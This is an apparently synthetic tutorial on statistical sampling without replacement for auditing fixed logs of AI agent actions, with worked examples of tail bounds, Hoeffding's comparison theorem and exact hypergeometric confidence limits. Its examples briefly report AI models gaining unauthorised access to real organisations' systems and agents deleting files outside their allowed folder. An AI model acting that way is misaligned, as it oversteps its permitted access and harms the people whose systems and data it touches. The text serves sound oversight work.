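# Sampling without replacement for auditing fixed logs of AI actions

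## The fixed log, the random sample and the question an audit answers

Audit sampling is a way to check a long record without reading all of it. The auditor picks items at random, judges each one against a rule, and uses the results to set a limit on how many items in the whole record break the rule. Accountants check invoices this way, and election officials check paper ballots. Here, the records are logs of AI systems' actions. The limit holds only if the auditor drew the sample in a way the mathematics allows for.

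AI logs are long. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a log may contain the user's instructions, the model's replies and reasoning text, its calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line, the tools' output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The paper calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset and suggests sampling some for closer review. There will be more such logs under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for another. The article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

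The events an auditor looks for can be very rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of the company's Claude models. The reviewers identified six runs (one in 23,501) in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 500 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the six. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. So few cases turn up that a person can easily weed out the false alarms, and the effort should go into not missing any. For much the same reason, an auditor usually cares most about an upper limit on the number of violations.

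### Terms and a running example

A log is the finite list of recorded AI actions under audit, and an entry is one recorded action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of action that matter for checking a policy: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals, and task handoffs between agents. A violation is an entry that breaks the rule being audited. Let N be the number of entries, K the number of violations, and n the number of entries the auditor reads. The violation rate is K/N, and the sampling fraction is n/N.

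Suppose a coding agent produced a log of N = 10,000 entries in 400 sessions, each a run of 25 entries from one task. The agent is forbidden to delete files outside its project folder. Unknown to the auditor, K = 100 entries violate this rule, a violation rate of 1%. The auditor has time to read n = 500 entries, a sampling fraction of 5%. On average, a random sample of this size will include five violations, but one draw may include two and another nine.

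Two kinds of bound account for that scatter. A tail bound is an upper limit on the probability that a sample result lies at least a stated distance from its expected value. For example, the sample rate (violations found, divided by n) may miss K/N by ten percentage points or more in at most 5% of draws, whatever K is. A confidence bound is a limit on the unknown quantity itself. The auditor computes it from the sample, and it is wrong with at most a stated probability. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, define an upper confidence bound as a number that the true rate does not exceed, with probability at least 1 − α. That probability comes from the random draw of the sample. Once the auditor has read the 500 entries, the bound is either right or wrong about this log, and "95%" describes how often the procedure succeeds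 across all the samples the auditor might have drawn.

### The fixed-log model

Each entry has the value 1 if it is a violation and 0 if it is not. In the fixed-log model, these N values are constants that the auditor does not know, and only the choice of entries to read is random. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, likewise treat the N objects as nonrandom and only the order in which the analyst observes them as random. They assume no probability distribution for the objects.

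*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the usual template to a 1923 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The template is to describe the finite population and how the sample is drawn, then derive what follows for the statistic. The standard first result is that the sample rate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals K/N. This is because each entry has the same chance n/N of being in the sample, so the expected number of violations found is K × n/N, and dividing by n gives K/N.

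That calculation does not depend on how the agent behaved. The 100 violations might fill four sessions, because the agent misread four tasks and deleted files at every step, or they might be scattered across 100 sessions. If every set of 500 entries is equally likely to be drawn, the chance of finding exactly five violations is the share of those sets that contain exactly five. That share depends only on N, K and n, so correlation between neighbouring entries does not affect it. The guarantee holds even if someone arranges the log to hide violations, provided that the log was fixed before the draw and that person could not predict which entries would be drawn.

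It matters whether the log is fixed before sampling begins. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies sampling from data that are still being written. An adversary submits one element at a time, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the current sample before choosing the next element. If the elements are numbers between 0 and 1, a simple and successful attack is to submit the midpoint of a working range, move to the upper half of the range if the sampler kept the number and to the lower half if not, and repeat. At the end, the kept numbers are exactly the smallest ones in the stream, and their median is far from the stream's median.

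This attack has limited relevance to auditors because it needs numbers of enormous precision and defeats questions that involve many thresholds at once, such as the median. For a single yes-or-no rule fixed beforehand, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's main theorem still gives a guarantee against the same adversary, though a weak one. Their formula covers reservoir sampling, a method that maintains a uniform sample of fixed size from a stream. For a sample of 500 entries, it puts the sample rate within about 12 percentage points of the stream's rate with 95% probability. Closing the log and writing down the rule before drawing the sample is far simpler.

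### Drawing with and without replacement

To draw a uniform sample without replacement, the auditor numbers the entries from 1 to 10,000 and picks one number at random, each with the same chance. The auditor reads that entry, strikes its number off the list, picks at random from the remaining 9,999, and continues until they have read 500 entries. Shuffling the whole list and reading the first 500 is equivalent, because both methods make every set of 500 distinct entries equally likely. In sampling with replacement, the number goes back on the list after each pick, so an entry can come up again. On average, 500 draws with replacement would reach only about 488 distinct entries, and the other 12 draws would be repeats.

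Practitioners therefore have little reason to draw with replacement. Theorists like it because it makes the draws independent, so each has a 1% chance of finding a violation regardless of earlier draws. The number of violations found then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in repeated coin tosses.

Without replacement, each draw depends on the ones before it. With 100 violations among 10,000 entries, the first pick has a 100/10,000 chance of hitting one. The second pick's chance is 99/9,999 (0.990%) if the first was a violation and 100/9,999 (slightly above 1%) if it was not. An auditor who has read 499 clean entries has a 100/9,501 chance (about 1.05%) of finding a violation on the last pick. The number of violations in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing balls from an urn without putting them back.

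This dependence helps the auditor, because each violation found makes the next one less likely and so pulls the sample rate back towards K/N. The gain can be worked out exactly. Write σ² for the variance of the values in the log, which for zeros and ones is (K/N)(1 − K/N), here 0.0099. With replacement the variance of the sample rate is

σ² / n.

Without replacement, any two draws have some common covariance c. If the auditor read all N entries, their sum would always be K and its variance would be zero, so Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0 and c = −σ²/(N − 1). Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, and dividing by n², gives

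(σ² / n) × (N − n) / (N − 1).

The second factor is the finite-population correction. Textbooks often print it as 1 − n/N. *Unifying design-based and model-based sampling theory* (2024) explains that both versions are right because each uses a different definition of the population variance. Dividing the sum of squared deviations in the log by N − 1 rather than N gives S², and the variance of the sample mean can then be written as (S²/n)(1 − n/N).

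The table gives the standard deviation of the sample rate in the running example, in percentage points, as the auditor reads more of the log.

| Entries read | Sampling fraction | With replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 0.445 | 0.434 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.199 | 0.172 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.100 | 0 |

The finite-population correction makes little difference at a sampling fraction of 5%, where it cuts the standard deviation by about 2.5%. It becomes substantial when the auditor reads a quarter of the log or more, and the sampling error falls to zero when the auditor reads the whole log. *Finite Population Sampling as n to N* (2026) calls that final drop structural, because no unobserved entries remain to cause variation. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) notes that an analyst who ignores the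 finite size of the population generally overstates the variance. For an auditor, that mistake is conservative and leads to some extra reading.

The variance gives a crude confidence bound through Chebyshev's inequality, under which a deviation of t or more has a probability of at most the variance divided by t². Whatever K is, σ² cannot exceed 1/4, so with 500 entries the variance without replacement is at most 0.000475, and a deviation of 9.75 percentage points or more has a probability of at most 5%. An auditor who finds five violations, a sample rate of 1%, can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 10.75%, or roughly 1,075 violations. The true number is 100, so the bound is valid but too loose to be of much use. Much sharper tail bounds exist. Many are proved for independent draws, but a comparison theorem extends a large class of them to uniform sampling without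 replacement.

### The count in this log and the rate in future

A sample from a log supports much stronger conclusions about how many violations the log contains than about how often the system will commit violations later. In *On the Distinction Between Enumerative and Analytic Surveys* (1953), the statistician W. Edwards Deming called studies of the material at hand "enumerative" and studies of the process that produced it "analytic". By his test, quoted on the blog Eight to Late (2008), a question is enumerative if reading 100% of the material would answer it completely, apart from the limits of the inspection method, and analytic if it would not.

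In the running example, an auditor who reads all 10,000 entries knows that K = 100. But even under the favorable assumption that the agent breaks the rule independently at each step, with a true probability of 1%, logs of 10,000 entries would mostly contain between 80 and 120 violations, so a perfect count leaves the underlying probability uncertain. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) formally separates the two sources of randomness, with one probability space for the process that generates the finite population and another for the sampling design. The finite-population correction also does not apply to estimates of the agent's later violation rate. Under the same independence assumption, an estimate from 500 entries has variance σ²/500, however short the log.

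An agent's steps build on one another, so their independence is doubtful, and the developer may change the model or users may bring new tasks. Provost (2011), writing on quality improvement in health care, says the main uncertainty in such forecasts comes from the difficulty of extrapolating to different conditions. Sampling formulas don't account for that uncertainty. The count in the log still matters for decisions about the logged work, such as whether to restore deleted files or read the remaining 9,500 entries, and almost everything that follows concerns that count.

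What a sample can show also depends on how the claim is worded. Under Zhao's rules for auditable claims, one authenticated exception contradicts the claim that every action met a policy, while supporting that claim requires evidence that the records captured every action and that each one conformed. Reading 500 entries out of 10,000 can therefore refute "the agent never deletes outside its folder" but cannot establish it. A sample can support a numerical claim, such as "at most 2% of the logged actions broke the rule".

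### Conditions for the guarantee

The fixed-log model assumes nothing about the agent, but it demands a good deal of the log and of the auditor.

1. The log must be complete and settled. An action that never reached the log has no chance of being in the sample, so the bound does not cover it. Zhao separates completeness from integrity: signatures can protect the entries that exist, but no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded.

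2. The auditor must know every entry's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the sample. Under uniform sampling this is n/N for all entries, here 5%. Dubois and colleagues also recommend strategic choices, such as runs that hit an error or finished suspiciously fast, and oversampling of rare but critical categories. These are good ways to find trouble. The raw violation rate in such a sample no longer estimates K/N, and the auditor can correct it only with known probabilities, none of them zero. If a filter (an automated rule or model that marks some entries for review) decides alone what people read, the unmarked entries have an inclusion probability of exactly zero.

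3. The verdicts must be correct. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume this outright for their main results. A reader who overlooks one violation in five obtains a bound on the 80 or so violations that he or she would recognise, and not on all 100. Some entries allow no verdict, because, as Nian and colleagues show, a single field missing from the record format can make a whole class of policies undecidable. Counting undecidable entries as violations keeps an upper bound valid, at the price of making it looser.

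4. The values must have known limits. For violations this is automatic, since every value is 0 or 1. It stops being automatic when the auditor measures damage in money. If one entry out of 10,000 caused a loss of ten million dollars and the rest caused none, a sample of 500 misses it 95% of the time, and nothing in the sample hints that it exists. Only a ceiling on the loss per entry, known beforehand, makes a bound on the total possible.

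5. The auditor must set the sample size or the stopping rule in advance. Someone who computes an ordinary 95% bound after every entry, and stops as soon as the number looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call this peeking, and the remedy they develop is the confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold together at every sample size. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise allow an auditor to choose the next entry, or to stop, in the light of earlier verdicts, so long as someone has proved that rule valid before the reading starts.

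## Proofs that bounds for independent draws survive uniform sampling without replacement

Chebyshev's inequality gave the auditor in the running example a limit of roughly 1,075 violations. In 1963, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a comparison theorem that makes tighter bounds available. It implies that many bounds proved for independent draws also hold, with the same formulas, for sampling without replacement.

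### Hoeffding's comparison theorem

Give every entry in the log a number, either the usual 1 or 0 or a severity score. Draw n entries by uniform sampling without replacement and call the sum of their numbers S. Then draw n entries with replacement from the same log and call that sum T. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, restate Hoeffding's result, his Theorem 4, as follows. For every continuous convex function f,

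E[f(S)] ≤ E[f(T)].

Here E is the expected value, the average over all possible draws. A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Squares, absolute values and exponentials are convex. When the inequality holds for every convex f, S is below T in the convex order, meaning roughly that S is less spread out around the same average.

When f is the squared distance from the expected sum, Hoeffding's theorem gives the known result that sampling without replacement has the smaller variance. *An Introduction to Permutation Processes* (Han, 2024) credits a well-known 1958 argument for this variance result to Debabrata Basu. Hoeffding's theorem also covers the average absolute error and every exponential, and it makes no assumption about the numbers in the log.

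Han also states the theorem for vectors, which helps an auditor who checks several rules in one reading. With ten rules, each entry gets a list of ten zeros and ones. The largest error among the ten sample counts is a convex function of those counts, so its expected value is no larger without replacement than with it.

### Proof by coupling

Han calls Hoeffding's original proof hard to digest and uses a shorter one from *Weighted Sampling Without Replacement* (Ben-Hamou, Peres and Salez, 2016). That proof adapts a two-urn construction from *Martingale Couplings and Bounds on the Tails of Probability Distributions* (Luh and Pippenger, 2011). It uses a coupling, which builds both samples from the same sequence of random draws so that S and T can be compared directly.

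1. Draw entries with replacement, and carry on past the nth draw. The first n draws are a sample with replacement, and T is the sum of their numbers.

2. Go through the same sequence and skip every repeat, until n distinct entries have appeared. These form a uniform sample without replacement, because the next new entry is always equally likely to be any of those not yet seen. S is the sum of their numbers. If n is 3 and the draws are entries 7, 3, 7 and 9, then T counts entry 7 twice and entry 3 once, while S counts entries 7, 3 and 9.

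3. The first n draws cannot contain more than n distinct entries, so every one of them belongs to the set that makes up S. Suppose someone knows this set but not the order of the draws. Swapping the labels of two entries in the set changes no probability, so each of the first n draws is equally likely to be any member of the set. The expected number on each draw is therefore the average over the set, S/n. Adding up n draws gives E[T | set] = S.

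4. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Applied to step 3, it gives f(S) ≤ E[f(T) | set]. Averaging both sides over all possible sets gives the theorem.

T is S plus an error that averages zero and comes entirely from repeats. Conversely, Ben-Hamou and colleagues cite a theorem by Strassen that a coupling of this kind exists whenever one quantity is below another in the convex order. Step 3 requires every entry to have the same chance at each draw, and with unequal weights only part of the comparison holds.

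### From the comparison to a tail bound

An auditor wants a limit on the probability that S reaches some value s, but the theorem is about expected values. A method named after Herman Chernoff connects the two using Markov's inequality: a nonnegative quantity with mean m reaches c or more with probability at most m/c. Luh and Pippenger work through the method for red and blue balls in an urn.

Choose any λ > 0. The sum S reaches s exactly when e^(λS) reaches e^(λs), so Markov's inequality gives

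P(S ≥ s) ≤ e^(−λs) E[e^(λS)].

The function e^(λx) is convex, so the comparison theorem allows T in place of S:

P(S ≥ s) ≤ e^(−λs) E[e^(λT)].

This replacement saves a lot of work. For zeros and ones, E[e^(λS)] is what mathematicians call a hypergeometric function (the source of the distribution's name), and it is awkward to evaluate. With T the draws are independent and the expected value splits into n equal factors. Writing p = K/N for the violation rate, each factor is e^λ with probability p and 1 otherwise, so

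E[e^(λT)] = (1 − p + pe^λ)^n.

The inequality holds for every positive λ, so the auditor may use the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Let s = (p + t)n, meaning that the sample rate exceeds p by t. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, finds the best choice by calculus:

e^λ = (1 − p)(p + t) / (p(1 − p − t)).

Substituting it gives the relative-entropy bound, often called Chernoff's bound:

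P(S/n ≥ p + t) ≤ exp(−n D(p + t ‖ p)),

where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The relative entropy D(a ‖ b) measures the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b. It is zero when a = b and grows as they move apart. When a and b differ, the bound shrinks exponentially as the auditor reads more entries.

### The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds

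Two other bounds come from the same argument with a simpler stand-in for E[e^(λT)]. Let μ be the mean of the numbers in the log, a and b the smallest and largest of them, σ² their variance, and ε > 0 the distance of interest. Hoeffding's bound is

P(S/n − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²).

The bound substituted here comes from a lemma that Bardenet and Maillard also state. If X has mean zero and always lies in an interval of length b − a, then E[e^(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²(b − a)²/8). Applying the lemma to the deviation of each of the n independent draws from μ, and setting λ = 4ε/(b − a)², gives the formula.

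Bernstein's bound also uses the variance:

P(S/n − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2σ² + (2/3)(b − a)ε)).

All of these bounds limit the probability that a sample contains too many violations. An auditor who wants an upper limit on K needs to bound the probability that the sample contains too few. Mulzer does this by counting the other outcome, here the compliant entries, and obtains P(S/n ≤ p − t) ≤ exp(−n D(p − t ‖ p)). Reversing the sign of every number in the log gives the lower-tail versions of the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds. To cover errors in both directions, the auditor adds the two probability bounds.

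An auditor who finds five violations among 500 sampled entries can use a tail bound to calculate an upper confidence limit on K. The auditor rules out each value of K for which the bound puts the probability of finding five or fewer violations below 5%. The largest remaining value is the upper limit, with 95% confidence. The table gives these limits, together with each bound on the probability of finding 15 or more violations when K is 100.

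| Bound | Chance of finding 15 or more | Upper limit on K after finding five |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | at most 67% | 647 |
| Bernstein | at most 0.24% | 311 |
| Relative entropy | at most 0.14% | 250 |

The exact chance of finding 15 or more is about 0.012% without replacement and 0.021% with it, so even the best of the three bounds is too large by a factor of about ten. Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it uses only the range of the numbers, so it must also hold for a log in which half the entries are violations and the variance is 0.25. The variance here is 0.0099. Bernstein's bound is tighter in this case, but Hoeffding's is slightly tighter when the violation rate is near one half. For zeros and ones, the relative-entropy bound is never worse than either, because it uses the exact value of E[e^(λT)] and the other two use upper bounds on it.

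Bernstein's bound requires the variance σ², which each candidate K fixes at (K/N)(1 − K/N) when the log contains only zeros and ones. With severity scores the auditor usually doesn't know σ², but the relative-entropy bound still works if the scores lie between 0 and 1. Mulzer's reason is that e^(λx) never rises above the straight line 1 − x + xe^λ on that interval, so the bound for a log of zeros and ones with mean p also holds for a log of scores with the same mean.

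None of the three formulas contains N. At a given violation rate, they produce the same result for a log of 10,000 entries as for one of ten million, and an auditor who has read every entry would still get a positive error probability. Serfling (1974) sharpened Hoeffding's bound by including the sampling fraction.

### A four-entry log in which one tail grows

Some tail probabilities are larger without replacement. If an auditor randomly draws two entries from a log of four that contains one violation, the probability of finding the violation is 1/2 without replacement and 7/16 with replacement.

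| Violations found | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6/16 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/16 |

The expected count is 0.5 in both columns. The expected square of the count is 0.5 without replacement and 6/16 + 4/16 = 0.625 with replacement, which is consistent with the theorem. But the chance of finding at least one violation is higher without replacement, at 1/2 compared with 7/16.

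An auditor who never reads an entry twice is slightly more likely to find a violation. In the running example, the chance of finding at least one is 99.42% without replacement and 99.34% with it. The difference comes from repeats, since with replacement one sample in 16 hits the same violation twice. The expected number of hits, counting repeats, is the same either way, so repeated hits in some samples leave fewer samples with any hit.

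Hoeffding's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only convex functions, and a tail probability is the expected value of a step function, which isn't convex. For example, the function for "at least one" is 0 at a count of 0 and 1 at every higher count. At a count of 1 it equals 1, which is more than 1/2, the average of its values at 0 and 2. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns students that the comparison cannot be applied to the finished statement of Hoeffding's inequality and has to be applied inside the proof, to the exponential function, which is convex.

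In the four-entry log, the relative-entropy upper bound on the probability of finding at least one violation is 3/4, and it holds whether the auditor draws with or without replacement. The exact probability with replacement is 7/16, which is too low to be an upper bound for draws without replacement.

The two distributions can't be very far apart when the sample is a small part of the log. *Exponential Bounds for the Hypergeometric Distribution* (Greene and Wellner, 2015) cites a result by Ehm that the probability of any event differs by at most (n − 1)/(N − 1) between the hypergeometric and binomial distributions. A sharper version of the formula gives 1/8 for the four-entry log, which is exactly the gap in the table's middle row. For 500 entries out of 10,000, the simple version gives about five percentage points. This is too loose for an auditor who has allowed for only a 5% total chance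 of error, since the true chance could then be 10%.

### Which tools transfer

By the theorem, a bound for independent draws also holds for uniform sampling without replacement if its proof limits the expected value of a convex function of the sum and everything else in the formula was fixed before the draw. Greene and Wellner likewise note that binomial bounds derived by the Chernoff method also hold for the hypergeometric distribution.

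| Tool | Does the comparison theorem carry it over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev's inequality | Yes | The proof uses a square |
| Hoeffding and relative-entropy bounds | Yes | The proofs use an exponential |
| Bernstein's bound with known variance | Yes | The proof uses an exponential |
| Exact binomial limits | No | A tail probability is the average of a step function |
| Bounds that use the sample variance | No | The variance estimate is random too |
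| Normal approximations | No | They rest on a limit theorem for independent draws |
| The bootstrap | No | It imitates independent draws |

A "No" means that the tool needs its own proof, and several of these tools have one. Exact binomial limits do, though the four-entry log shows why we should not assume they are valid without it.

An auditor who measures damage in money may want to replace the unknown σ² in Bernstein's bound with the variance of the sample. But if the sample misses the few very costly entries, its variance is too small and the limit comes out too low. A proof must also bound the probability of this error, and the comparison theorem covers only the sum. Bardenet and Maillard therefore derive a separate bound for sampling without replacement that doesn't require knowing the variance.

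Normal approximations treat the sample rate as following a bell curve. Their usual justification, the central limit theorem, assumes independent draws. Sampling without replacement has its own central limit theorems, which Han traces from Wald and Wolfowitz in 1944 to Hájek, who gave a necessary and sufficient condition in 1961. These results apply as the sample and the log grow. They don't guarantee 95% coverage at n = 500, and rare violations are a hard case. In the running example, the count has mean 5 and standard deviation 2.17, so the matching bell curve puts about 1% of its probability on negative counts.

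The bootstrap redraws n values with replacement from the entries already read, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results to measure error. If all 500 entries read are clean, every redrawn sample is clean too, so the bootstrap's upper limit is zero violations, whatever the other 9,500 entries contain. The simplest normal approximation fails the same way, because its estimated standard error is zero. The ordinary bootstrap also omits the finite-population correction, but this omission is conservative because it makes the estimated error larger.

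Even the bounds that transfer do so only if the sample size is chosen in advance, because the theorem compares S and T at a fixed n.

### Negative association as a second route

The same bounds also follow from another property of uniform sampling without replacement, called negative association. Random quantities are negatively associated if, for any two groups of them with no members in common, every increasing function of one group has a covariance of zero or less with every increasing function of the other. Ben-Hamou and colleagues note that values drawn uniformly without replacement have this property. If one part of the sample has many violations, the rest therefore tends to have fewer.

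The link to the Chernoff method is short. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the values drawn. For λ > 0, the functions e^(λX₁) and e^(λ(X₂ + … + Xₙ)) are both increasing and depend on separate draws, so the expected value of their product is at most the product of their expected values. Splitting off one draw after another gives

E[e^(λS)] ≤ E[e^(λX₁)] × … × E[e^(λXₙ)].

The right-hand side is what independent draws would give. From here, the proofs of the Hoeffding, Bernstein and relative-entropy bounds go through as before.

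For zeros and ones, a weaker property that anyone can check by hand is enough. The chance that j particular draws all turn out to be violations is

(K/N) × ((K − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((K − j + 1)/(N − j + 1)),

and no factor exceeds K/N = p, so the product is at most p^j. Mulzer shows that this inequality alone implies the relative-entropy bound. He also presents a 1979 proof by Chvátal that uses it to count groups of violations. A sample with S violations contains "S choose j" groups of j violations, and on average there are at most "n choose j" times p^j of them. Multiplying by (τ − 1)^j for some τ ≥ 1 and adding up over j gives, by the binomial theorem, E[τ^S] ≤ (1 + (τ − 1)p)^n. With τ = e^λ this is the comparison theorem for the exponential function, proved without a coupling.

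Negative association also supports statements about separate parts of a sample, which a comparison of totals cannot. Suppose two people each read 250 of the 500 sampled entries. In the running example, each has about a 7.9% chance of finding no violations. By negative association, the chance that both find none is at most the product of these chances, about 0.62%; the exact figure is 0.58%. The same reasoning applies if the readers use different cut-offs. If one raises an alarm at the first violation and the other at the third, the chance that neither raises an alarm is at most the product of their separate chances of not raising one.

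## Exact calculations for counts of violations

For an auditor who finds five violations among 500 entries, the tail bounds gave upper limits of 647, 311 and 250. Each bound replaces the true probability of a low count with a larger value that has a simpler formula. But if every entry either breaks the rule or doesn't, the distribution of the count depends only on N, K and n, and a computer can calculate it exactly.

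### The two distributions

Let S again be the number of violations found without replacement. Its hypergeometric distribution is

P(S = x) = (K choose x) × (N − K choose n − x) / (N choose n),

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The denominator counts all possible samples. The numerator counts the samples that contain x of the K violations and n − x of the N − K compliant entries.

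Let T be the number found with replacement, and write p = K/N. Its binomial distribution is

P(T = x) = (n choose x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x).

In the running example, the chance of finding exactly five violations is 18.1% without replacement and 17.6% with it.

### Confidence limits by elimination

To find an upper limit on K, the auditor eliminates values as with the tail bounds, but uses exact probabilities. At 95% confidence, this means rejecting every K for which the chance of seeing the observed count or a lower one is 5% or less. This chance falls as K grows, so the rejected values are all those above the upper limit. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson method for both the binomial and the hypergeometric distribution.

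The auditor's statement is wrong only if the count is low enough to make the auditor reject the true K. The chance of getting the highest count that would lead to this mistake, or any lower count, is at most 5%, because otherwise the auditor would not reject K at that count. This is the chance of a mistake, and it is usually somewhat below 5% because counts are whole numbers.

When a sample of 500 entries contains five violations, the chance of finding five or fewer is 5.05% if K = 206 and 4.90% if K = 207. The exact limit is therefore 206, the largest K not rejected at the 5% cutoff, which allows at most 201 violations among the 9,500 unread entries. Some published formulas instead return the first rejected value, here 207. *Sharp Finite Statistics for Quantum Key Distribution* (Mannalath, Zapatero and Curty, 2024) defines its limit this way, so the matching claim is "fewer than 207".

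### When the sample contains no violations

Suppose all 500 entries are clean. Each draw has to miss all K violations among the entries still unread, so the chance of this result is

P(S = 0) = (1 − K/N) × (1 − K/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − K/(N − n + 1)).

For N = 10,000, the product is 5.06% at K = 58 and 4.81% at K = 59, so the exact limit is 58. With replacement, every factor is 1 − K/N, so the product is 5.19% at K = 59 and 4.93% at K = 60, and the binomial limit is 59.

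If the auditor reads 5,000 entries and finds no violations, the upper bound on violations in the log is four by the exact method and five by the binomial method. Without replacement, the chance of a clean sample is 6.25% at K = 4 and 3.12% at K = 5. With replacement, it is 8.2% at K = 5 and 4.97% at K = 6.

The binomial limit can be too high here, but never too low. The denominators in the exact product shrink from N to N − n + 1, so each factor is at most 1 − K/N and the whole product is at most (1 − K/N)^n. The exact method therefore rejects every K that the binomial method rejects.

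If an auditor samples n entries and finds no violations, they can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the violation rate p. Taking logarithms gives −n ln(1 − p) = ln 20, which is about 2.996. Since −ln(1 − p) is slightly larger than p, the solution is slightly below 2.996/n, so rounding up to 3/n is safe. Claiming a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean entries. The same calculation gives the number of unmarked entries people must label to rule out rare misses by a filter. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln 100, or about 4.6.

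The table gives the largest K that each method allows after a clean sample from 10,000 entries.

| Clean entries read | Rule of three | Binomial | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 295 | 293 |
| 500 | 60 | 59 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| 2,500 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 9,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the binomial method still allows two violations even though the auditor has read the whole log. That result would be reasonable for a sample drawn with replacement, because 10,000 such draws would miss about 37% of the entries.

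Textbooks often allow the binomial approximation when the sample is at most about 5% of the population. *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers* (2026) proves a version of this rule for infinitely large populations, where the accuracy of the approximation near the centre of the distribution depends on the sampling fraction and not on the sample size. When a sample contains no violations, the binomial upper limit is valid at any sampling fraction, so the 5% rule affects only its precision.

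There is also a shortcut that accounts for the log's length. Dudley (2007), in *An exposition of the Uhlmann (1966) inequality*, points out that the hypergeometric formula doesn't change if K and n are swapped. We can therefore suppose that the auditor marks the 500 entries to read before K violations are placed in the log at random. The first violation misses the marked entries with probability 0.95, and each later one has a slightly smaller chance of missing them if all the earlier ones did. The chance of a clean sample is therefore at most 0.95^K, which falls below 5% once K exceeds 58.4. If the auditor has read half the log, the chance is at most 0.5^K and the cut-off is 4.3. Rounded down, the cut-off equals the exact limit in every row of the table except the first, where the shortcut gives 298.

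### A hypergeometric count as a sum of independent variables

When the sample contains violations, comparing factors one by one no longer works. A comparison is still possible because Vatutin and Mikhailov showed in the early 1980s that a hypergeometric count has the same distribution as a sum of independent yes/no variables, generally with unequal probabilities.

The number of violations in a sample has the same distribution as the number of heads from independent tosses of suitably biased coins, even though draws without replacement depend on one another. If an auditor draws two entries from a log of four that contains two violations, the chances of finding zero, one or two violations are 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Two independent coins that land heads about 21.1% and 78.9% of the time give the same chances of zero, one or two heads. Neither coin corresponds to a particular entry or draw, and each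 draw on its own has a 50% chance of finding a violation.

The two percentages come from the polynomial (1 + 4u + u²)/6, whose coefficients are the three chances. Its roots are −2 − √3 and −2 + √3, or about −3.73 and −0.27. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) reviews the theorem that connects these roots to the percentages. A list of probabilities belongs to a sum of independent yes/no variables exactly when its polynomial has only real roots, and each root equals −(1 − π)/π, where π is the probability of a yes for one of the variables. Solving for π gives 0.211 and 0.789.

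Greene and Wellner state the representation for samples no larger than either K or N − K. This excludes the running example, where the auditor reads 500 entries and the log contains only 100 violations. Ai and Pelekis (2026), in *On lower bounds for hypergeometric tails*, state the representation without this restriction. For the running example, one can also exchange K and n, write the count as a sum of 100 variables, and add 400 more that are always zero.

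### Comparing the tails

In 1956, Hoeffding compared sums of this kind with the binomial distribution. Let A be a sum of n independent yes/no variables whose probabilities average p, and let T be binomial with n trials and probability p. In the version that Tang and Tang give, for whole numbers k,

P(A ≤ k) ≤ P(T ≤ k) if k ≤ np − 1, and

P(A ≥ k) ≤ P(T ≥ k) if k ≥ np + 1.

The second line restates their inequality for the upper tail. By the same theorem, A is also below T in the convex order.

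The variance of a sum of n independent yes/no variables with average probability p is np(1 − p) minus the sum of the squared differences between the individual probabilities and p. The count therefore varies less when the probabilities are more unequal. For a hypergeometric count, the subtracted part must equal np(1 − p)(n − 1)/(N − 1), the amount by which the finite-population correction reduces the variance.

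Together, the two results imply that the tails of a hypergeometric count are no larger than the binomial tails at thresholds at least one away from the expected count. In the running example, where the expected count is five, the chance of finding two or fewer violations is 11.7% without replacement and 12.3% with replacement.

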